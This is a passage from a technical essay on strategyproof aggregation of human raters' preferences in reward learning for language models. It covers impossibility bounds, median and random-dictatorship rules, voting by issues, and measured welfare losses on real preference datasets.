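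*Strategy-proof Choice of Acts* does give a full description for a related problem, in which people report their beliefs about an uncertain world and the value they place on outcomes. If a rule is strategyproof and efficient, meaning it never selects an outcome when another would be better for everybody, it must pick somebody's favourite in every state of the world. This suggests a strong pull towards dictatorship, but a learner with high average welfare need not be efficient in this sense.

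### A proof that only rescales preferences

Proving the bound on the approximation ratio doesn't require describing the strategyproof rules. Multiplying all of a rater's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which lotteries the rater prefers, so a strategyproof learner must give the rater equally good lotteries before and after the scaling.

Suppose there are five raters and five responses, and rater i gets a small reward ε from response i and nothing from the rest. If the learner deploys response i with probability pᵢ, rater i's expected reward is εpᵢ. If reporting a reward of 1 instead of ε raised pᵢ, this rater would exaggerate. If it lowered pᵢ, a rater whose true reward was 1 would report ε. A strategyproof learner must therefore keep pᵢ the same for both reports.

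The five probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/5. If that rater's true reward rises from ε to 1 and the others stay the same, the best attainable total reward becomes 1. The learner still deploys the response with probability at most 1/5, so its expected total is at most 1/5 + ε, and the ratio is at most 1/5 in the limit as ε approaches zero. The same argument gives 1/k for k raters, whether or not the learner randomizes, so the published bound on the ratio is correct.

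Lee (2019), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, uses almost the same instance to show why voting theorists put all voters on a common scale. Lee assumes that every strategyproof rule depends only on rankings, but the rule of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen is strategyproof and depends on more than rankings. The argument above relies only on the weaker fact about rescaling.

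This instance gives a weaker result for suboptimality. Its best average reward is 1/k, so the loss it proves is (k − 1)/k², which is 0.16 for five raters and about 0.01 for a hundred. Two equal groups of raters give a stronger result. Suppose half the raters value only response a and the other half value only response b, all at ε. The learner must give one of these responses, say a, a probability of at most 1/2. If we raise the rewards of a's supporters to B, one rater at a time, the probability of a cannot change, by the same reasoning as before. The best average reward is now B/2, but the learner attains at most slightly more than B/4.

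Every strategyproof learner can therefore lose about B/4 in average welfare, however many raters there are. The published theorem does not specify a value for B. If B is at least 4, the two camps are enough to produce a loss of at least (k − 1)/k. When k is odd, this still holds with camps that differ in size by one rater. But if no reward may exceed 1, the two-camp argument establishes a loss of only about 0.25, well short of the 0.8 stated in the theorem for five raters.

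With exact reports, the remaining question about learners that use chance is whether the loss must reach (k − 1)/k when favourites are worth 1. In the published instance, every rater's rewards run from 0 to 1, so they can't be rescaled. On that common scale, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that no strategyproof rule guarantees 94% of the best welfare once there are three voters and three alternatives. If voters may be indifferent between alternatives, the same paper proves that the guaranteed share is at most on the order of 1/√k, but this requires about 10²⁴ alternatives for a hundred voters. Both results bound the ratio of the welfare achieved to the best welfare, and a low ratio implies a large loss only if the best welfare is high.

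### What changes with a finite number of labels

With finitely many labels, a different argument settles the matter, and its conclusion is harsher than the published one. Hold everyone else's data fixed and let z(θ′) be the expected feature vector of the deployed policy when rater i labels with weights θ′. Suppose the rater's true weights are cθ for some small positive c, so the preferences point in the direction of θ but are weak. Strategyproofness requires

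⟨cθ, z(cθ)⟩ ≥ ⟨cθ, z(θ′)⟩

Divide both sides by c and let c approach zero. The rater's labels approach coin flips, and because only finitely many patterns of labels are possible, z(cθ) approaches z(0). Therefore

⟨θ, z(0)⟩ ≥ ⟨θ, z(θ′)⟩

The same inequality must hold for a rater with weights −θ, which reverses it. The two sides are therefore equal for every θ, so z(θ′) = z(0). This means the policy's expected features are the same whatever weights the rater uses to label. Applying this to each rater in turn shows that no rater's labels affect those features.

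In a problem with m responses that each have their own feature, such a learner deploys a fixed lottery over the responses, so at least one response has a probability of at most 1/m. If all k raters assign that response a value of 1 and every other response a value of 0, the learner loses at least 1 − 1/m. This loss is at least (k − 1)/k when there are at least as many responses as raters. The published bounds therefore hold for every finite number of comparisons, with or without randomness.

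Random dictatorship also fails the definition when it has to work from labels. Suppose it collects one comparison between a and b from each of five raters, draws one rater at random, and deploys the response that rater marked. A rater who prefers a by 0.2 marks it 55% of the time if honest. Labelling as if the gap were 4 would raise that to 98%. The rater gains by exaggerating their preference, although only by 0.017 in expected reward, since the rule draws them one time in five. If each rater instead gives 101 comparisons and the rule deploys the response the drawn rater marked most often, the gain falls to about 0.006.

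The argument relies on raters whose preferences may be arbitrarily weak, which the model allows. If every rater's preferences had some minimum strength, we could not take the limit. The argument also relies on exact strategyproofness. Random dictatorship in this example is ε-strategyproof for a small ε that shrinks as the labels accumulate.

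## Does the loss grow with raters, with rater types or with possible responses?

A guarantee of 1/k of the best attainable welfare, where k is the number of raters, gets weaker with every rater the developer adds. With 1,000 raters, it is only 0.1%. But the five-rater instance behind the bound gives every rater a different favourite. Many real raters want the same thing, and in that case k overstates how much welfare could be lost.

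### Raters who want the same thing

Suppose the k raters fall into t types of equal size, and raters of the same type have the same reward function. If we rebuild the instance with one private favourite per type instead of one per rater, a dictator's favourite pleases the dictator's whole type, so it yields welfare of about 1/t instead of 1/k.

For types of unequal size, let pₛ be the share of raters who belong to type s, and let each type's favourite be worth 1 to its members. Random dictatorship draws a rater of type s with probability pₛ. The favourite it then deploys gives 1 to a share pₛ of the raters and at least 0 to the rest. Expected welfare is therefore at least

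Σₛ pₛ · pₛ = Σₛ pₛ² ≥ 1/t

The sum of squares is the probability that two raters drawn independently belong to the same type, and it is smallest when all types are the same size. The calculation uses only each rater's favourite response, so raters who share a favourite count as one type even if they disagree about everything else.

| How 1,000 raters divide into types | Welfare that random dictatorship secures |
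|---|---|
| 1,000 types of one rater | 0.001 |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.25 |
| 400, 300, 200, 100 | 0.30 |
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 0.52 |
| 997, 1, 1, 1 | 0.99 |

Raters of the same type don't have to agree exactly. If the values that any two of them place on a response never differ by more than δ, each gets at least 1 − δ from the other's favourite, and the guarantee falls only to (1 − δ)Σₛ pₛ².

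No strategyproof learner can guarantee more than 1/t of the best welfare when there are t equally large types of rater and rewards have no common scale. This follows from a copying argument by Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen. Any strategyproof learner for 1,000 raters can be turned into a learner for four raters by copying each report 250 times. If one of the four lies, the original learner receives the same lie from 250 raters with identical rewards. If these raters switch to the lie one at a time, no switch can raise the reward of the rater who makes it, so no switch can raise the reward of the others in the group either. The four-rater learner is therefore strategyproof, and the bound for four raters applies to it. The same argument shows that a strategyproof learner resists collusion among raters with identical rewards, though not among raters whose interests merely overlap.

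The sum-of-squares guarantee depends on every type's favourite being worth the same. Otherwise, random dictatorship guarantees only a fraction of the best total reward equal to the smallest type's share of raters. Suppose 999 raters value response a at 0.00001 each, and one rater values response b at 1. The best choice is b, with a total reward of 1. Random dictatorship picks b with probability 0.001, so its expected total is 0.011. As the majority's preference weakens further, the ratio approaches 0.1%, the same as for 1,000 raters with nothing in common, although there are only two types. A coin toss between a and b would secure half.

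### A short list of responses limits the loss

Raters cannot manipulate a rule that ignores them and chooses uniformly at random among all m responses. This rule picks the best response with probability 1/m, so its expected welfare is at least 1/m of the maximum when rewards are non-negative. The developer can limit the worst-case loss to a factor of k or m, whichever is smaller, by using this rule when m is smaller than k and random dictatorship otherwise.

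Further improvement is impossible while rewards can have any scale. The rescaling argument that proved the 1/k limit also applies when m of the raters each value a different response very slightly and the others value nothing. It shows that a strategyproof learner can guarantee at most 1/m of the best welfare.

The published proof of the k-fold loss uses more responses than raters. For learners that use randomness, Kleine Buening and colleagues bring the loss within ε of (k − 1)/k by adding at least 4/ε shared responses to the k private favourites. With 1,000 raters and ε = 0.001, that is at least 5,000 responses in total.

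Deterministic learners, by contrast, can have a large welfare loss even with only three possible responses. A strategyproof one either lets a single rater determine the outcome, which can reduce the ratio to about 1/k, or never deploys one of the three responses, which may be the only one any rater values.

For a language model, m is too large for the uniform rule to be useful. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. But when rewards are linear in d features, the number of features also limits the loss. Assume the responses' feature vectors span all d dimensions, and choose the d responses whose vectors φ₁, …, φ_d have the determinant of largest absolute value. Any other response has a feature vector φ that is a combination of these:

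φ = c₁φ₁ + … + c_dφ_d

By Cramer's rule, |cⱼ| is the absolute value of the determinant with φ in place of φⱼ, divided by the absolute value of the original determinant. The original has the largest absolute value available, so |cⱼ| ≤ 1 for every j. Welfare is linear in the features and never negative here, so the welfare of any response is at most the sum of the welfares of the d chosen responses. A uniform lottery over those d responses therefore has expected welfare of at least 1/d of the best welfare.

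The same argument covers many prompts if we replace each response's feature vector with each policy's average feature vector. The best worst-case guarantee is therefore one divided by the smallest of k, m and d. If a network's last layer has 4,096 features, that ratio stops falling once there are 4,096 raters.

These results are not a reason to use such a lottery, because it would rarely give a unanimous population its favourite response, whereas random dictatorship always would. The comparison shows that a learner's worst-case ratio improves little when it takes its raters' preferences into account.

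With finitely many labels, an exactly strategyproof learner must deploy the same expected features whatever labels the raters give. It can therefore guarantee no more than 1/min(m, d), a bound that does not depend on k.

### Two responses

With only two responses, majority voting is strategyproof without using chance, but it doesn't account for how strongly each rater prefers a response. Suppose 501 raters prefer a by 0.01, 499 prefer b by 1, and each rater's less preferred response is worth 0 to them. Majority voting selects a, which gives an average reward of 0.005, while b would have given 0.499. A coin toss would have given 0.252 on average.

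Majority voting can therefore fall below any fraction of the best welfare, while the coin toss never falls below half, the most that any strategyproof learner can guarantee here. If everyone prefers the same response, though, majority voting achieves the best welfare and the coin toss may achieve only half of it. The case for majority voting depends on supporters of the two responses caring about equally strongly. If the gap between the two rewards is the same size for every rater, the response with more votes also has the higher total reward.

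### Putting every rater on the same scale

Voting theorists often give every voter the same gap between best and worst reward by convention. They subtract each voter's reward for the worst alternative and divide by the difference between best and worst, so everyone's rewards run from 0 to 1. Range voting asks voters to score the alternatives on this scale and elects the one with the highest total. It maximises normalised welfare if voters are honest, but it is not strategyproof, because a voter can help their favourite by dishonestly scoring a strong rival at 0.

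Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen ask how closely a strategyproof rule can approximate range voting. They assume that no voter is indifferent between two alternatives. They concede that their convention for scaling each voter's rewards is arguably ad hoc, but some convention is necessary because preferences over lotteries determine those rewards only up to an added constant and a positive scaling factor. In reward learning, their convention would give a rater who barely cares the same influence on measured welfare as one who cares deeply. It would also discard the information in the labels about the size of reward gaps.

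A common scale rules out instances in which one strong preference competes with many faint ones. With many voters, however, random dictatorship and a uniformly random choice still guarantee only a constant multiple of 1/m. A majority vote between two randomly drawn alternatives guarantees less, on the order of 1/m².

The paper improves on 1/m with a simple mixture. With probability 3/4, its rule chooses uniformly among all alternatives. Otherwise it draws a voter at random and chooses uniformly among that voter's √m favourites, rounded down. This secures at least 0.37/m^(3/4) of the best normalised welfare for any number of voters from two up and any number of alternatives from three up. The proof splits into three cases:

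- If the best alternative has an average reward of at most 2/m^(1/4), there is little to lose. Every voter gives some alternative a reward of 1, so the uniform draw already secures enough.
- If voters like many alternatives, with rewards that add up to at least m^(1/4)/2 for the average voter, the uniform draw often hits one they like.
- In the remaining case, a share of at least 1.48/m^(1/4) of the voters have the best alternative among their √m favourites, so the draw from one voter's favourites finds it often enough.

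Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also prove that, with enough voters, no strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than a constant times 1/m^(2/3) of the maximum welfare, where m is the number of alternatives. The same limit applies to rules that consult one randomly drawn voter, even if they use the strength of that voter's preferences. The table uses the constant 5 from their proof, which requires at least 20 alternatives.

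| Responses m | Uniform choice secures | The mixture secures | Ceiling for rules based on rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.2% | 23% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.037% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0012% | 0.05% |

They report that Lee later matched the order of the ceiling with a different mixture, of random dictatorship and a draw from one voter's m^(1/3) favourites. The exponent 2/3 is therefore exact for rankings. For rules that combine the intensities of several voters, the paper proves only the 94% ceiling, which leaves a very wide gap.

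An example with 1,001 responses and 1,100 raters illustrates the profile behind the lower ceiling. A thousand raters each have a different favourite and rank response z last. The other hundred each value z at almost 1 but rank ten other responses slightly higher, with a different ten for each rater. Response z has a total reward of about 100, and no other response has much more than 2. A rule that picks one rater at random will probably pick one who ranks z last, and even z's supporters rank ten responses above it. The rule selects z with probability below 1%, and its expected total reward is about 3% of z's.

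On average, however, z is worth only 0.09, so the rule cannot lose more than that. The earlier instance, in which every rater ranks a shared response just below 99 private ones, does produce a large loss. If its five raters are replaced by 100 equal groups, each with 100 private responses, a strategyproof rule based on rankings achieves expected welfare of at most about 0.02 in the worst case, while the best possible is nearly 1. These figures are the same whether each group has one rater or a million. So on a common scale, a large loss requires many responses and many groups with separate favourites, but not many raters.

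Much of the loss in these results may come from relying on rankings. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey of how much welfare voting rules lose, describes 2018 work by Bhaskar and colleagues on multi-winner elections and participatory budgeting with normalised rewards. They found that the best randomized strategyproof rules are essentially based on rankings, and that these rules come within logarithmic factors of the best ranking-based rules, strategyproof or not. In those problems, requiring strategyproofness therefore adds comparatively little to the loss from using only rankings.

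### Do language models resemble the worst case?

A language model has enough possible responses for every group to have its own favourite. The worst case also requires each group's favourite to be nearly worthless to everyone else, which is less plausible because most people want answers that are fluent and on topic, whatever else they want.

Shared tastes of this kind reduce the loss. Suppose each rater's favourite is worth 1, and each rater gets at least c from every other type's favourite. Random dictatorship then secures

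c + (1 − c) Σₛ pₛ²

With four equal types and c = 0.6, that is 0.70 instead of 0.25. The loss is at most (1 − c)(1 − Σₛ pₛ²), or 0.30 here.

A high c can be partly an artefact of the scale. If gibberish scores zero, every sensible answer may score above 0.9, and the disputes that raters care about fall within the top tenth of the scale. The approximation ratio then looks excellent for almost any learner that avoids gibberish.

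Contested questions come closer to the worst case. On a political question, two camps may each prefer their own partisan answer, while both would accept a careful answer that treats each side fairly, which a language model can easily write. This fair answer is the shared second choice from the impossibility proof, with two types instead of k. If the camps are equal in size, random dictatorship deploys each partisan answer half the time and never deploys the fair one, losing up to half the best possible welfare.

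Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss from random dictatorship on real choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and language-model responses. The language-model data came from Community Alignment, which has more than 200,000 pairwise judgements by over 3,000 annotators in five countries. The researchers kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 judgements, reduced the responses to 15 interpretable features and fitted a weight vector to each annotator. They measured welfare relative to tossing a coin between the two responses, and random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in all four datasets. The loss was smaller in datasets with larger average majorities. The datasets generally lacked the damaging pattern in which a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

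This is encouraging but does not test the shared-second-choice problem, because each query in the data offered only two responses and so could not include two partisan answers and a compromise. Fifteen features may also fail to capture favourites that only a few people share, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that fifteen are enough in practice. On held-out comparisons, the fitted weights predicted annotators' choices 74.5% of the time, so they may miss a good part of what distinguishes one annotator from another. In a stronger test, many raters would judge the same long list of answers to a contested prompt, including attempts at compromise.

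### Paying raters to be honest

Payments could eliminate the loss. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism deploys the response with the highest total reported reward and charges each participant for the reward that others lose because of their report. In the two-rater example, rater 1 would have to pay the 1/2 that rater 2 lost through the lie, which is more than the 1/4 that rater 1 gained. If people value money and model behaviour in the same unit, honesty is optimal and the mechanism attains the best welfare for any number of raters. Sun, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, and Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, design payment rules for language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that such rules often extend VCG, but avoid payments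 because they are often impractical. Raters usually expect the developer to pay them, whereas advertisers expect to pay for influence. The developer would also have to express each rater's reward in money, but comparisons reveal it only in units of label noise.

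## Which choice problems allow exact strategyproofness at a smaller loss?

Without payments, a developer can still avoid the impossibility theorems if the raters' preferences are restricted enough. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that a voter may rank the alternatives in any order. If some orders never occur, a rule must prevent gains from lying for fewer pairs of true and false rankings, and rules other than dictatorship can be strategyproof. The main results of this kind assume that the learner receives each rater's reported preferences exactly, rather than estimating them from noisy comparisons.

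### The median on a line

The oldest example is a choice along a line, such as how long an answer should be. A voter's preferences are single-peaked if the voter has one favourite point and likes outcomes less as they move away from it in either direction. This excludes a rater who likes very short and very long answers but dislikes medium ones. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, pairwise majority voting selects the median of their favourites and is strategyproof (recounted in Weymark, 2011, *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*).

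Suppose three raters want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. The median is 200. The rater who wants 600 can report any number above 200 without changing the outcome, and a report below 200 would only make answers shorter. Similarly, the rater who wants 100 can report any number below 200 without changing the outcome, and a report above 200 would only make answers longer. The third rater already has what they want.

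*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes all the rules of this kind. A rule is efficient if it never picks an outcome when everyone would prefer another. If a rule for k voters is efficient, strategyproof and treats the voters alike, it must take the median of the k favourites and k − 1 ballots that the designer fixes in advance. When half of the fixed ballots lie at each end of the line, the result is the ordinary median of the favourites. Moulin considered only rules that use just the voters' favourite points, but Weymark shows that every efficient strategyproof rule uses only those points.

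If the other ballots stay fixed, a voter can bring about any outcome within some interval. The median rule picks the point in that interval closest to the voter's favourite. In the example, the rater who wants 600 words can bring about any length from 100 to 200 words, and the rule picks 200.

How much welfare the median loses depends on how each voter's loss grows with distance from their favourite. If every voter loses one unit for each word of distance, the median is the best outcome, because moving away from it takes the answer further from more voters than it brings closer. If the loss grows with the square of the distance, the mean is best. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, identify the strategyproof rule with the highest expected welfare under several such measures. When welfare is measured by the L2 norm,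 which gives extra weight to long distances, and favourites are drawn uniformly from the line, the best rule spaces the fixed ballots evenly. It is also the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that when every voter asks for one end or the other, the outcome divides the line in proportion to their numbers.

### Features that the policy can set independently

A single feature with linear rewards is an even simpler case. A rater with weight θ on the feature gets a reward of θz from it when its average level is z. If z can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, each rater's favourite level is −1 or 1, and the median of these favourites is the level the majority prefers.

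Several features are harder to handle than one, because a policy that changes one feature may have to change another. Moulin called an extension to two dimensions "a difficult but motivating goal". Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming the box condition, which requires a policy for every combination of feature levels in [−1, 1]ᵈ. Their learner maximises the reward given by the coordinate-wise median of the reported weights. As with averaged weights, the chosen policy then sets each feature to −1 or 1, and only the sign of the feature's median weight matters.

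To see that honesty is optimal, suppose the number of raters is odd and one of them has a positive weight on feature j. If the median is positive when this rater is honest, the feature is already at the level the rater likes best. If the median is negative, more than half of the reports are negative, all from other raters, so the level is −1 whatever this rater reports. The same argument covers a rater who dislikes the feature. Since a report about one feature affects only that feature's level, and the rater's reward is a sum over features, honesty is best on all of them at once, whatever the others report.

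The published proof assumes that the median equals one of the reported weights. With an even number of raters, the median is usually defined as the average of the two middle values, and then the proof fails. Two raters with weights 0.2 and −0.5 have a median of −0.15, but the first can raise it to 0.25 by reporting 1. A developer can avoid this by always taking the lower of the two middle values, or always the higher.

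The median learner loses nothing on a feature if the raters' median and mean weights have the same sign. If the signs differ, it sets the feature to the wrong end and loses twice the size of the mean weight. Writing θ̄ⱼ for the mean weight on feature j, and summing only over the features where the signs differ,

SubOpt = 2 Σⱼ |θ̄ⱼ|

If every rater's weight on a feature has the same size, the loss on that feature is zero, regardless of how many raters there are or how evenly they split. If the sizes vary between b and B, the loss is less than B − b. A developer who knows that raters' weights on each feature are similar in size can therefore have exact strategyproofness with little loss, if the box condition holds.

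That condition requires a wide range of available responses to each prompt. A single policy must be able to achieve both the highest possible average directness and the highest possible average number of caveats. It can only do this by maximising both features on every prompt. So each prompt on which both features can vary must have a response that is as direct as possible and also has as many caveats as possible, as well as a response for each of the other three combinations of extremes. If d features can vary on a prompt, it needs at least 2ᵈ responses. The roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens are enough for at most 1,561 features, but a network's last layer may have 4,096.

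The impossibility proof relies on a problem that violates the box condition. In that problem, each response has its own feature, so the average level of each feature equals the probability of the corresponding response. These probabilities add up to 1, so the policy cannot raise one without lowering another.

### When features trade off

Without the box condition, a rater can manipulate the coordinate-wise median even with two responses and three raters. Suppose again that each response has its own feature, so a rater's two weights are the rewards for the two responses.

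| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rater 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Median, all honest | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Median, rater 1 reports (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| True welfare | 0.50 | 0.53 |

If every rater is honest, the learner compares medians of 0.4 and 0.5 and deploys response 2. Rater 1 prefers response 1, and can get it by reporting a weight of 0.9 on it instead of 0.4. Rater 3 could get the same result by reporting 0.2 instead of 0.5 for response 2. Under the box condition, rater 1's lie would have no effect, because both medians are positive before and after it. Here the learner has to trade one feature off against the other, so the sizes of the medians matter as well as their signs.

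The learner can avoid this by taking the median of the raters' gaps between response 1 and response 2, which are 0.1, −0.6 and 0.4. The median gap is 0.1, so the learner deploys response 1, and no rater can gain by misreporting their gap. This is a majority vote, and it yields 0.03 less welfare than response 2 would because it ignores how strongly rater 2 objects. The attainable feature levels lie on a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and measured along that segment they form a one-dimensional box. The median failed only because the learner took medians of the original features.

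### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this approach to many queries and features. In their model, a deployed system faces queries drawn from a known distribution, and each query q offers two responses. Let α_q be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second. A model with weights θ chooses the first response with the Bradley–Terry probability p_q, which depends on ⟨α_q, θ⟩. The model's impact is the vector

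ψ(θ) = E_q[(p_q − 1/2) α_q]

A model's impact, ψ, is the average feature vector of its responses minus the average that a coin toss would produce. Rater i's expected reward, relative to the coin toss, is ⟨θᵢ, ψ⟩. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every rater, even if they answer individual queries differently.

If the model could choose each p_q freely between 0 and 1, its possible impacts would form a zonotope, the shape formed by adding line segments, one for each query. The zonotope is a box when the responses to each query differ in only one feature. For example, if there are two equally common queries, one whose responses differ only in directness and one whose responses differ only in caveats, the zonotope is a square. Adding a third query, where the first response is more direct and also has more caveats, turns the square into a hexagon, because no model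 can make answers as direct as possible on all three queries while keeping caveats to a minimum.

A model with d weights can't set the probabilities for thousands of queries independently, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can produce every impact in the interior of the zonotope. Exactly one weight vector produces each such impact, apart from changes in directions that no query tests. The model can only approach impacts on the boundary, by making its weights ever larger. Welfare is linear in the impact, so the welfare optimum lies on the boundary.

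On this set, they define a family of strategyproof rules that they call voting by issues. For each query, the learner works out from rater i's reported weights which response the rater prefers, and records a vote s_{qi} of +1 for the first or −1 for the second. A function f_q turns the k votes into a number between −1 and 1. The number may not fall when a rater switches from −1 to +1, and it must be +1 or −1 when the raters are unanimous. The first response then gets probability (1 + f_q)/2, and the expected impact is

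ψ = (1/2) E_q[f_q(s_{q1}, …, s_{qk}) α_q]

Rater i's expected reward is (1/2) E_q[f_q ⟨α_q, θᵢ⟩]. The rater's vote on a query affects only that query's term. If the rater prefers the first response, the term increases with f_q, so a vote of +1 is best, and if the rater prefers the second, −1 is best. Reporting the true weights casts the best vote on every query. Exaggerating the weights does not help, because the learner uses only the sign of the rater's preference on each query.

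If the rule treats raters alike, f_q depends only on how many of them support the first response. Its values for 1, 2, …, k − 1 supporters then correspond to Moulin's k − 1 fixed ballots. Placing half of these values at each end gives majority voting, and spacing them evenly gives random dictatorship. With three raters, the evenly spaced values are −1/3 and 1/3, so a response with two supporters gets probability 2/3. The rule that Jennings and colleagues single out as proportional therefore has the same average effect on each query as random dictatorship. Every choice of values between those for majority voting and random dictatorship is also strategyproof.

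Avoiding the impossibility theorems depends on each query having two responses. With three responses that each have their own feature, the attainable probabilities form a triangle, which is not a sum of line segments, so voting by issues no longer applies. A developer could first narrow each prompt to two candidate answers, but the theorem doesn't cover how to choose them, and a rater might gain by influencing that choice.

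Wojtowicz and colleagues adapt a short proof from voting theory to show the earlier result that every strategyproof rule gives each rater the best item on a menu. With the other raters' reports fixed, rater i's menu is the set of expected impacts that rater i's possible reports could produce. If the rule is strategyproof, an honest report must lead to the rater's favourite item on this menu, since otherwise the rater would gain by submitting a dishonest report that does. Conversely, if the rule always gives each rater their favourite item on a menu that depends only on the others' reports, a lie can only get them another item on the same menu, which they like no better. Under majority voting with three raters, for example, a rater decides exactly those queries on which the other two disagree. Under random dictatorship with k raters, the menu consists of the corners of a copy of the zonotope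 shrunk to 1/k of its size, so each rater always has some influence, but only a little.

### Pooled comparisons as random dictatorship

A developer can implement random dictatorship without drawing a rater at random, because the model's own randomness in answering can replace the draw. Each rater's favourite impact is a corner of the zonotope, and the average of these corners also lies in the zonotope. If the average lies in the interior, a single weight vector produces exactly that impact and so gives every rater the same expected reward as the draw would. If it lies on the boundary, a single model can come as close to it as the developer likes.

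Standard pooled training comes close to doing this by accident. Let m_q be the share of labels on query q that favour the first response. When the developer fits one weight vector to everybody's labels by maximum likelihood, the condition for the best fit is

E_q[p_q α_q] = E_q[m_q α_q]

If the training queries have the same distribution as the deployment queries, the fitted model has the same impact as a system that answers each query by drawing one of its labels at random. If raters also always mark the response they prefer, the label shares become vote shares, and pooled learning becomes a form of voting by issues, which is strategyproof. If, in addition, each rater contributes the same share of labels on every query, pooled learning is exactly random dictatorship.

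With noisy labels, the result is no longer exact. A rater's influence on a query then grows with the size of the gap they report. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by multiplying their weights by any number above 1, so no report is optimal.

A rater can gain only a little by exaggerating, though. Suppose k raters contribute equally and one of them prefers the first response by g. If that rater is honest, their labels favour it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), and exaggerating can raise this to almost 1. The rater's gain in expected reward is therefore less than g/(k(1 + eᵍ)), which never exceeds 0.28/k. With 1,000 raters, that is less than 0.0003, on a scale where an honest rater who prefers one response by 1 chooses it 73% of the time.

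Noise also reduces welfare when all raters are honest. If they all prefer the first response by 0.2, the pooled model chooses it only 55% of the time and achieves a tenth of the possible improvement over a coin toss.

These results assume that the deployed model answers with the fitted probabilities. In the earlier example of two raters and a profitable lie, rater 1's lie raised the more direct response's share of the labels from 47% to 53%. If the model answers with those probabilities, the lie raises rater 1's expected reward by about 0.015. If it always picks the response with the higher score, its answer switches completely and rater 1 gains 1/4. Developers who train a policy to maximise the learned reward move it towards always picking the higher-scoring response. Because all queries share the same weights, a rater's labels on one query can then also change the model's answer to another,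 so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Losses on real choices

The four datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues used to measure the loss from random dictatorship differ considerably in size and difficulty. In the kidney data, people decided which of two patients should receive a transplant, based on features such as years of waiting and years of life gained. In the food data, 19 people involved in the 412 Food Rescue programme chose between possible recipients. The trolley problems came from Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups to spare. As with the language-model data, the researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and treated the observed queries as the ones a deployed model would face. They compared the welfare optimum, pooled learning, random dictatorship with equal weights, and rules that limit the harm to any individual.

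The table lists the reported losses for random dictatorship, as a share of the best possible improvement over a coin toss. The average majority margin is the majority's share of people minus the minority's, averaged over queries. The numbers of people and comparisons come from the test of how well the fitted weights predict choices held back from the fitting.

| Choices | Features | People | Comparisons per person | Correct predictions | Average majority margin | Welfare loss |
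|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 77 | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 19 | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 200 | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Random dictatorship therefore captures between 58% and 84% of the possible improvement over the coin toss, far more than in the worst case. A zonotope is symmetric about the coin toss, so the worst model is as far below it as the best model is above it. Each loss would therefore also be half as large here if the scale started at the worst model instead of the coin toss.

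The losses shrink as agreement grows, which fits a bound that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove. With equal weights, random dictatorship loses at most

D · (1/k) Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖

where D is the diameter of the zonotope and θ̄ is the raters' mean weight vector. If the raters' weights lie close to their mean, the loss has to be small.

For pooled learning, the paper plots the distribution of welfare across people. Some language-model annotators did worse under pooled learning than they would have under a coin toss. The same happened under random dictatorship and at the welfare optimum. Rules with a floor on each person's welfare prevented this harm but lowered average welfare. When choices were precise, welfare varied least across people under random dictatorship in all four datasets.

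The figures in the table may overstate the loss that strategyproofness requires, because random dictatorship is only one of the rules that voting by issues allows. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one response, 20% prefer the other, and all care equally. Majority voting always chooses the first response, which is optimal. Random dictatorship chooses it 80% of the time and achieves only 60% of the possible improvement over a coin toss. More generally, if the gap between the two responses were the same size for every rater and query, random dictatorship would lose at most 1 minus the average majority margin, and majority voting would lose nothing. All four measured losses are below that limit. The experiments did not include majority voting on each query, the obvious rule to try next. Its loss would depend on how often a minority cares much more than the majority.

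The trolley result deserves the least confidence because the fitted weights predict only 60% of choices, where guessing would get 50%. Much of the apparent disagreement between people may therefore be estimation error. Assuming linear rewards seems to be a smaller problem. When the researchers added squared features, the fit improved on both of their measures only for kidney allocation. If the quadratic model were right, choosing policies as if rewards were linear would lose 1.1% of welfare for kidney allocation and no more than 4.0% in any dataset.

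The food data also suggest that the box condition did not hold for the choices participants faced. Under that condition, people who agree on which direction of each feature is better want exactly the same policy. The 19 participants mostly agreed on those directions and differed in how much weight they gave each feature. Yet they split about 76 to 24 on the average query, because the recipients they chose between were better on some features and worse on others.

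## How does the pessimistic median of estimates work, and how truthful does it make raters?

If a learner has the raters' exact weights and the box condition holds, taking the median weight on each feature removes any reason for raters to lie. In practice, a learner has only finitely many noisy labels, and it would have to ignore them to be exactly strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore allow a small possible gain from lying. Their learner, the pessimistic median of estimates, estimates how uncertain each rater's weights are and picks the policy that does best in the worst case within that uncertainty.

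### The algorithm

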